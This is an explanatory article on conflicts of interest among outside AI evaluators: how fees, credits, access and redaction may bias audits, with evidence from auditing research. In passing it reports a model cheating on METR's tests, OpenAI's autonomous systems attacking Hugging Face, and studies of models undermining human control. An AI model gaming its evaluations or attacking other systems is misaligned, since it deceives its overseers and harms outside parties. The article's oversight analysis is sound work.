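# Commercial conflicts of interest in third-party AI auditors and red teamers

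## Who checks AI systems from outside, and who pays them?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its practices. These evaluators include nonprofit research groups, consultancies, startups and government institutes. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

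The argument for outside evaluators is that a company testing its own model also wants to sell it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the pressure this puts on internal safety teams, who may narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than purely internal review.

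Outside evaluators also need an income, and nearly every way of earning one gives them some stake in what they find. Those whose clients dislike bad news earn more when they find nothing wrong, while those that sell protection against AI failures or bet against a developer's shares earn more when they find a problem. Finance and environmental inspection have decades of experience with both conflicts, but the AI field has very little.

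At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators could still only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. The few with deeper access worked under confidential contracts that developers had agreed to voluntarily. After news spread that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, which are outside organisations whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as one such evaluator in September 2026. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published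 on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's version much narrower than the company had promised, with no access to internal chat and tight limits on talking to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An Illinois law, the first of its kind in a US state, will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits. Auditing is a small trade that has depended on goodwill, but developers may soon be legally required to buy its services. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded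 evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled who should pay for this work.

### What outside evaluators do

**Model testing** measures what a model can do or tends to do, and the results come with a judgment about risk. In 2026, METR published a summary of a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run similar tests, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

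**Red teaming** is narrower and more hostile. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. A red team reports the vulnerabilities it finds, often with a working attack for each, so the developer can check them fairly easily by running the attacks again. It is harder to interpret a red team's failure to find anything, which could mean either that the system is strong or that the attackers weren't skilled enough.

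A **company audit** covers the organisation, not just the model. Strictly speaking, an auditor checks a company against a stated standard or its own claims and signs a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing of frontier developers in their full sense, with deep access to private information, did not yet exist. But they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR has since reviewed more of Anthropic's risk reports, each time giving an outside opinion on the company's own risk analysis.

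A second example began in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and the public will get a version from which OpenAI may ask to have non-public information removed.

**Certification** turns an audit into a mark that buyers can rely on without reading the audit. In consumer goods, companies pay Underwriters Laboratories for its certificate because some customers avoid products without one. The closest equivalent in AI is a standard for insurers proposed by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). Brundage and colleagues cite it as a sign that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

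**Public rankings** compare developers with one another, usually from published documents. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, a table of grades. **Watchdog reports** also need no invitation from the company, but they focus on particular failings. The two can overlap, as when AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on their safety practices, marked Google down on security for disclosing too little.

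These activities differ in how much the reader has to take on trust. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has reviewed developers' safety work, distinguishes producing new facts from analysing existing evidence. He also asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out. Outsiders can rework a ranking that uses only public documents, but they cannot do the same with METR's reviews of Anthropic because part of the evidence is confidential. An evaluator's motives matter most when outsiders cannot see all the evidence, and embedded evaluation will make such cases more common.

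The developer's reason for bringing in an outside assessor also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, lists three purposes for outside assessment. An assessor may confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Supplying staff is useful, but it is a service to the developer, so readers of a safety report that names an outside assessor should ask which of these jobs the assessor did.

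### Where the money comes from

Most evaluators have several kinds of income. In the table below, "silence" means that the evaluator gains by reporting few or mild problems, and "accusation" means that it gains by reporting many or grave ones. The right-hand column is inferred from who gains from what, and shows the direction of each incentive but not its strength.

| Source of income | Example | Does it reward silence or accusation? |
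|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation | Silence, if the developer can hire someone else next time |
| Free computing credits | METR uses free tokens from developers; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | Silence, but more weakly: the developer can cut off the supply, yet the credits are not profit |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individuals fund METR | Depends on the donor: one who fears AI may favour alarming results, one with money in AI may favour calm |
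| Government contracts | The European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance | Depends on the agency: a regulator building a case wants findings, a ministry promoting its AI industry may not |
| Investors | Startups that sell evaluations | Whatever the startup's customers reward; silence if the investor also owns part of the developer |
| Sale of security products | Apollo Research advertises a product, Watcher, beside its research | Accusation, since every flaw helps to sell the remedy |
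| Insurance premiums | AIUC's proposed standard for insurers | Both: fear sells policies, lenient checks win clients, and claims punish whoever overlooked the problem |
| Bets on share prices | Activist short sellers, who bet that a share will fall and then publish accusations against the company | Accusation |

The clearest conflict of interest arises when a developer pays its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding for this work, but is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation.

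Free credits can also create a conflict of interest, though a less obvious one. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use what it describes as significant free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. Testing a frontier model at length is expensive, so a developer could limit METR's work by ending the free supply.

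Evaluators funded by philanthropy have no paying client to please, but they may still want to please someone else. METR argues in *Why donate?* that independent funding helps keep its research accurate, which is surely right as far as developers' money is concerned. Yet Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, found that critics attack some evaluators, including people at METR, for being too close to the companies they examine and also to the effective altruism movement, whose members and donors have long worried about AI catastrophe. Closeness to the companies would be expected to make evaluators understate the dangers of AI, while closeness to the movement would be expected to make them overstate those dangers.

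Insurance differs from the other rows in the table because an insurer that has to pay for an AI failure loses money when its evaluator overlooks a danger and loses customers when its evaluator reports one that doesn't exist. In theory, this gives the insurer a reason to want accurate evaluations. The incentive holds only if the policy covers the harm and the insurer can afford the claim. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms because the risks are new, hard to measure and possibly catastrophic.

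### Conflict of interest, real and apparent

A conflict of interest is a stake, payment or relationship that could sway an evaluator's judgment, whether or not it does. The definition concerns the evaluator's situation, so honest people can have conflicts and usually do. Anthropic uses a similar test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

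An evaluator is actually biased when its report differs from the one it would have written, on the same evidence, without a stake in the result. It can be biased without lying, for example by picking an easier test, stopping its search a week early, or writing "limited" instead of "serious" in the summary. Outsiders rarely see these choices. To show bias, someone has to compare the report with one by a disinterested evaluator, or with what later came to light.

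Outsiders do see ties that create an appearance of bias, such as payments, past jobs and marriages. For instance, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he was appointed after the investigation had ended. This tie is a source of distrust, as Curi reports, but it is not evidence that the investigation got anything wrong. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well placed to judge what models can do. Their reply has some merit, because a rule against every tie would exclude many of the people who understand the systems.

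The appearance of a conflict still does damage, because a correct report changes very little if nobody believes it. Disclosure is the usual remedy. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and to state the remaining ones in its assessments of companies. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it leaves the incentive unchanged.

### Misses and false alarms

A biased evaluator can fail to report a real problem (a miss) or report one that is not real or is much smaller than stated (a false alarm). Income that rewards silence should lead to misses, and income that rewards accusation should lead to false alarms.

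An evaluator's reports of flaws can be more or less reliable than its clean reports, so it helps to count false alarms and missed flaws separately. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw. A timid evaluator reports four models, all of them flawed, and misses the other six. Readers should believe its reports of flaws, but its clean reports are much less informative. About 6% of the 96 models it passed are flawed, compared with the 10% that readers could have assumed before testing. An eager evaluator reports 20 models, of which nine are flawed. Readers should doubt its reports of flaws, since 11 of the 20 are false alarms, but they can trust its clean reports, since only one of the 80 models it passed is flawed.

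Money is only one cause of either error. CDT says it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that tests can be too easy to give any warning or too hard to detect risks within a model's reach. An evaluator paid by the developer may therefore miss a risk simply because its test was badly designed.

Some evaluators knowingly risk scoring companies too harshly. Shlegeris describes two ways to rank a company that discloses nothing. If evaluators use their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying quiet. If they assume the worst, companies have a reason to disclose more, but some of the low scores will be undeserved. AI Lab Watch assumed the worst when it gave Google a poor security score, and some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then told others that they found the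 ranking less credible.

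## How can payment change what an evaluator reports?

### Hiding a flaw to keep a client

An auditor who finds a serious flaw in a client's model can report it or keep quiet. A client who dislikes the report can hire someone else next year. But if the auditor keeps quiet and the flaw later comes to light, the auditor may face lawsuits and lose the trust of everyone else who relies on its work. If only money mattered, the auditor would gain by hiding the flaw whenever:

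(added chance of losing the client) × (renewal value) > (chance of exposure) × (cost of exposure)

The renewal value is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client in later years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this value is $10 million, that reporting the flaw raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, and that being exposed for staying silent would cost the auditor $40 million. Silence is then worth 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million, so the threat of exposure deters the auditor only if the probability of exposure is at least 5/40, or 12.5%.

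The idea that future income from a client threatens an auditor's independence comes from DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981). In her model, an auditor has to learn how a new client works, so the current auditor can do the job for less than a newcomer and charge more than its costs. Knowing this, rival firms bid below cost for the first year, a practice called low-balling. The winner recovers its loss only if it keeps the client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) adds that clients change auditors more often after a critical report, but it has only indirect evidence that the fear of dismissal makes audits worse.

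An auditor's other clients can give it a reason not to be lenient with the one it is auditing. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats an auditor's expected future income as a safeguard of quality, because bad work puts that income at risk, and the safeguard is strongest when fees come from many clients. Suppose an auditor has 20 clients worth $10 million each, and a scandal over one of them would drive away a fifth of the rest. The scandal would cost it $38 million. An auditor with only three such clients could lose at most $20 million from the other two, so it would take a higher chance of exposure to deter it. Evaluators of frontier AI are closer to the second case, because there are only a few frontier developers. The safeguard also fails if the other clients don't mind having a lenient auditor.

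There is some evidence that auditors' concern for their reputations can counter the incentive to write gentler reports for clients who pay more. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in possible financial distress, auditors' larger clients, who bring in more money, were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations.

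Exposure usually comes late, which makes it a weaker deterrent. If the $40 million loss is five years away and the auditor discounts future money at 10% a year, the loss counts as about $25 million today, and the chance of exposure has to reach 20% to deter the auditor. The person who signs the report may be even harder to deter because, as Moore and colleagues point out, a partner's career can depend on a single client even when the firm's survival does not.

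Hiding the flaw completely is the riskiest way to please a client. Suppose the auditor instead reports the flaw but calls a serious problem "limited", and this removes 30 of the 50 percentage points of added risk. Softening the report is then worth $3 million. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the auditor knew better, so the chance of exposure might be only 3%, for an expected cost of $1.2 million. If hiding the flaw carried a 15% chance of exposure, the auditor would expect to lose money by hiding it but still make money by softening the report. Client pressure therefore probably leads auditors to soften findings more often than to omit them.

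If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, the left side of the inequality falls to nearly zero. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested such an arrangement.

### Shopping among honest auditors

A developer can get an undeserved clean report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and three auditors each have a 20% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, all three find the flaw 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the time. In the other 49% of cases, at least one auditor produces a clean report, which the developer can publish while withholding the others. With five auditors, the chance of at least one clean report rises to 67%.

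A clean report is less informative if the developer commissioned several and published only the best. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw, and that each auditor independently misses the flaw 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If each developer hires one auditor and publishes whatever it concludes, about 2% of the models with clean reports are flawed. If each developer hires three and publishes only the best report, about 5% are. The auditors are equally careful in both cases, but in the second, readers don't see the reports that developers withheld. If developers had to publish all three, a flawed model would get three clean reports less than 1% of the time.

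The calculation depends on auditors missing flaws independently. Auditors who all run the same public test tend to miss the same flaws, so a developer gains less by asking several of them, and readers gain less from seeing all the reports.

A rule that developers must publish every report would not stop all shopping for lenient evaluators. A developer can ask evaluators beforehand how they would test its model, or ask their earlier clients how strict they were, and then hire only the most lenient, so that no unfavourable report is ever written. Strict evaluators lose work, and over time the market may be left with lenient ones who believe in their own methods. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies issuing mortgage-backed bonds could choose among rating agencies in much the same way, and economists have since measured how much this inflated the ratings.

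### Accusing for profit

An evaluator that earns money from accusations is tempted to make doubtful ones. It gains by publishing a doubtful claim when the expected income exceeds the expected loss from being refuted. Developers can find such claims hard to refute because the evidence that would clear them may be confidential.

The harm to readers depends heavily on how common real flaws are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw and an evaluator detects 80% of the flaws. If it also accuses 5% of the 900 sound models, it makes 80 true accusations and 45 false ones, so 64% of its accusations are true. If it accuses 30% of the sound models instead, it makes the same 80 true accusations but 270 false ones, so only 23% are true. If 300 of the 1,000 models were flawed, 53% of its accusations would be true even at that 30% rate. An evaluator that picks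 its targets well, going after only companies that already look suspicious, can therefore be more reliable than its false-alarm rate suggests.

An evaluator can wrongly accuse 30% of sound models without fabricating any results. Suppose it runs seven independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, and publishes an accusation whenever a model fails any of them. A sound model would pass all seven only 70% of the time. The extra tests would also catch more real flaws. But if one model in ten is flawed, only about 27% of the accusations would be true, even if the tests caught every flaw. This is like shopping among evaluators, except that the evaluator picks the worst result from its own tests. To judge an accusation, readers would need to know how many tests the evaluator ran.

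### Bias without dishonesty

Moore and colleagues' theory of "moral seduction" holds that most professionals with a conflict of interest do not notice how much it biases them. They scrutinize evidence they dislike, accept evidence they like, and sincerely believe their conclusions. The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator knows the truth and decides what to do about it, which Moore and colleagues argue is usually wrong.

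The theory also describes how small concessions can lead to larger ones. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding it together. This sequence is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An evaluator that reviews a developer's risk reports year after year could make larger and larger concessions in the same way.

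In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. All of them judged whether the company's accounting complied with the rules. Auditors working for the company approved it 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

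The gap is modest, and the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so auditors might well agree about clearer ones. But the gap appeared even though no money depended on the answers and the only difference was a line identifying the employer. The participants also had reasons to be careful, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction.

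A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, which a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and they earned a bonus if it came close to the professors' figure. Sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but according to Moore and colleagues, the estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

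These private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who had a fixed fee, agents who had a share in the outcome, and agents who hoped for future business from the client. This is evidence against replacing contingent fees, which depend on the evaluator's conclusion, with flat ones, but it is weak because the experiment had only 56 agents and the sums were a few dollars. Fees may also influence what people publish without changing what they believe.

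The buyers' agents wanted a low valuation and came to believe in one. An evaluator working for an AI developer's critics, or for a firm that sells protection against AI failures, is in a similar position. If this kind of unintentional bias is common, investigators won't find it by searching for incriminating emails, and heavier penalties for lying will do little, since the evaluators don't think they are lying.

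These experiments give less support to the worry that auditors are lenient because they start from the client's work. Half the auditors in the first experiment had to work out their own answer before judging the company's, and they were no stricter than the others. The worry is plausible because psychologists have found that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve or reject what the client has written. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also start from the company's own analysis.

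### What disclosure changes

Disclosure is supposed to let readers correct for a conflict of interest. This works only if readers know how large the bias is and disclosure doesn't make the evaluator more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found problems with both assumptions.

In their experiment, students estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, gave them advice. The estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimate was high, and the experimenters revealed this conflict to only some of the estimators. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in a dissertation of the same title, gives the average advice in each case:

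| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimate, hidden from the estimator | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimate, disclosed to the estimator | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimators knew of the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice too little and earned less than they would have without the warning. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two likely reasons for the exaggeration. Some advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and others feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. A follow-up study strongly supported the second explanation.

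Sah (2019), in *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, repeated a later version of the experiment that used house prices. She again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but it had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. When she combined her data with the original study's, those people were still financially worse off with disclosure. Her earlier experiments, though, had found that disclosure makes advisers more careful in some settings. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that the laboratory evidence conflicts, but argue that disclosure does best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious.

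Some of the harm depends on meeting in person. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws. 52% of people followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed nothing, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed a stake in it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that might seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. The effect shrank when people could decide in private or when someone else told them about the stake. A regulator or journalist reading an AI audit should therefore feel little of this pressure, but a safety team working beside an embedded evaluator might feel it.

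Knowing that the developer paid for an AI audit tells readers which way the audit is probably biased, but not how much to discount its findings. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they saw it together with unconflicted advice, but only when the conflicted advice was clearly biased, both sources were accurately labeled, and both pieces of advice arrived at the same time. Readers of AI audits rarely have an unconflicted second opinion for comparison.

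Research on health and safety warnings suggests that when disclosure helps, it is usually because the people disclosing change their behaviour. An evaluator, for example, might turn down a payment it would be embarrassed to reveal. Disclosing procedures can also be more useful than disclosing motives. If a developer lists every evaluator it hired, or an accuser lists every test it ran, readers know how many there were and can allow for shopping around for a preferred result.

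### When readers can check the evidence

Economists have a more hopeful theory about interested parties. In what they call a persuasion game, a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose five developers have each run a safety test that anyone can repeat, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. If they all stay silent, a reader will assume each scored the average, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 then do better by publishing. Once they have, the silent ones average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. That lowers the average to 1.5, which gives the developer with a 2 reason to publish too. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and the reader can infer its score.

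*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) describes when this reasoning works. A reader may learn the truth even from a single interested party if the reader understands that party's interests and knows what evidence it could have produced. For a naive or ill-informed reader, competition between interested parties is generally not enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other would hide.

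AI Lab Watch used similar reasoning when it assumed the worst about security measures that Google had not disclosed. The theory supports that assumption only if Google could have disclosed its measures safely. Publishing details of a security system can help attackers, so companies may stay silent whether their security is good or bad.

Accusations can meet the condition that evidence must be checkable more easily than assurances can. A red team's motives hardly matter once the developer has run the team's attack and seen it work. In the earlier example, a reader who could test all 350 of the careless evaluator's accusations would end up with the same 80 real flaws as a reader of the careful evaluator's report, but would waste 270 checks. No single test can confirm a clean report, so a financial stake in one is more worrying than an equal stake in an accusation that comes with proof.

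Much of what evaluators write falls between proof and bare assertion. They can shade it, but large distortions carry worse consequences for them than small ones. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed parties who want opposite decisions. Under reasonable assumptions about what the decision maker believes, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision maker cannot always tell which. Hearing both a paid auditor and a hostile critic would therefore help a regulator, but would not guarantee a correct decision. The regulator's task is probably harder in practice, because a critic outside the company usually knows less than an auditor inside it. Vaccari also found that when one party faces worse consequences for misreporting, the other reveals more as well, so penalising auditors for false clean reports could make critics more truthful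 too.

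## How do AI evaluators depend on the companies they assess?

Evaluators rely on AI developers for computing credits, access to models and future jobs, and some share owners or donors with them. In most cases known by December 2026, such a tie is documented but has not been shown to have changed a finding. The clearest case of an altered result is a public leaderboard that let developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. In other cases, developers have mainly influenced what evaluators could examine and how much evidence they could publish.

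### Money and free credits

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have supplied them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so taking millions of dollars' worth of them is hardly different from taking money.

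METR uses the tokens that developers supply for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that stopped supplying them would disrupt more than the assessment it disliked. Tokens are less flexible than cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them. METR responds that it relies on donations, which let it choose its own research. The tokens still tie METR to the developers it assesses, but nobody has shown that they changed a METR finding.

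OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the payment can be money, free credits or both, it never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. An assessor who accepts may still hope to be hired again. Transluce is accepting no payment for its current work at OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. Apollo Research gets computing resources and help from OpenAI's staff. Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

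Donations from developers' employees are another source of money. METR refuses them, but AVERI, an institute Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, accepts them from staff who are not executives. Brundage has defended this by saying that such donors know the companies' weaknesses and want more accountability, though they may also own shares in their employers. AVERI proposes how audits should work but does not conduct them, so any influence from donors would affect its standards rather than a verdict on a particular company.

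### Permission to look and permission to publish

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In a footnote, METR says both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and that the review changed neither the report's conclusions nor its tone. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk based on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

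The report included findings unfavorable to OpenAI. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. The cheating also made the main result nearly useless. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

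METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI. So even if the approval process changed nothing, some of the evidence for METR's reassuring conclusion came from the company it was assessing.

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors, which require written approval before publication and treat anything discovered with an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can remove real mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute findings it dislikes. An evaluator who expects a dispute may leave out a sentence before OpenAI sees the draft, and that omission would not appear in any record of changes to the draft.

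Anthropic and OpenAI now offer better terms to their embedded evaluators. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with the terms OpenAI gave its assessors. The details for Anthropic come from Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those for OpenAI come from Transluce's announcement and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

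| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for a team of six | Limited to an agreed subject for each assessor |
| Power to block a report | None | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but it can't remove Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable |

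Anthropic gives METR more access and stronger publication rights than it gives its other evaluators, so METR's terms are not its standard ones.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before the public reads about them. Delaying is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a judgment that a model is too risky to release, because that judgment loses much of its value once the model is out.

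OpenAI also controls which of its employees Apollo can talk to freely, because it must approve them in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

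Under these rules, an employee who thinks a safety test was badly run might hesitate to say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders learn what they have missed through such conversations.

### What redaction did to METR's November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of how redaction works in practice. METR assessed how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the development of the company's next models. Between August and late October, it received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

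Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

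By METR's account, Anthropic changed the published evidence but not the conclusion. Still, readers who suspect METR of being too gentle or too alarmed can't use the same data to reach a different conclusion. METR did have the right to say where redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, which is much better than leaving the omissions unmarked.

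The same project also gave some evidence that METR will contradict a company it depends on. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, and METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

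METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of an earlier Anthropic report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

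An evaluator that cared only about keeping Anthropic happy would not have published these reviews. They are the best available evidence that METR has not withheld criticism in exchange for access. But they can't show whether a team with no ties to Anthropic would have been even harsher, because no such team has seen the same material.

### How access becomes something to lose

A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fees has no contract renewals to lose, but it can still lose access to companies' models. Its staff joined to study the most advanced models, its donors give money for that purpose, and only a handful of companies can grant access to them.

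Much of METR's work depends on developers' cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists, it wrote 12 in partnership with developers, all about OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR sometimes tests models after release without the developer's help, but it has little chance of seeing an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model without the company's cooperation.

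Several developers gave METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. A developer that disliked the exercise could decline to take part in the next one.

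Gyges argues that no one has to threaten METR's staff, because they are clever enough to know that Anthropic can withdraw its permission whenever it likes. Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company that employs thousands. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The evaluators' desks and company laptops match that comparison more closely than their legal powers do, since a bank can't make its examiners leave.

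Transluce's work at OpenAI is a small example of the same incentive. Both sides intend to follow the current six-week project with a more complete assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees may take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

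Transluce has arranged some protection. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Publishing the refusals is probably the stronger safeguard, because it makes them embarrassing for OpenAI, but it works less well if Transluce learns which requests OpenAI will refuse and stops making them.

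Apollo has been more openly critical. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI saw the job as limited to "one part of one model's training".

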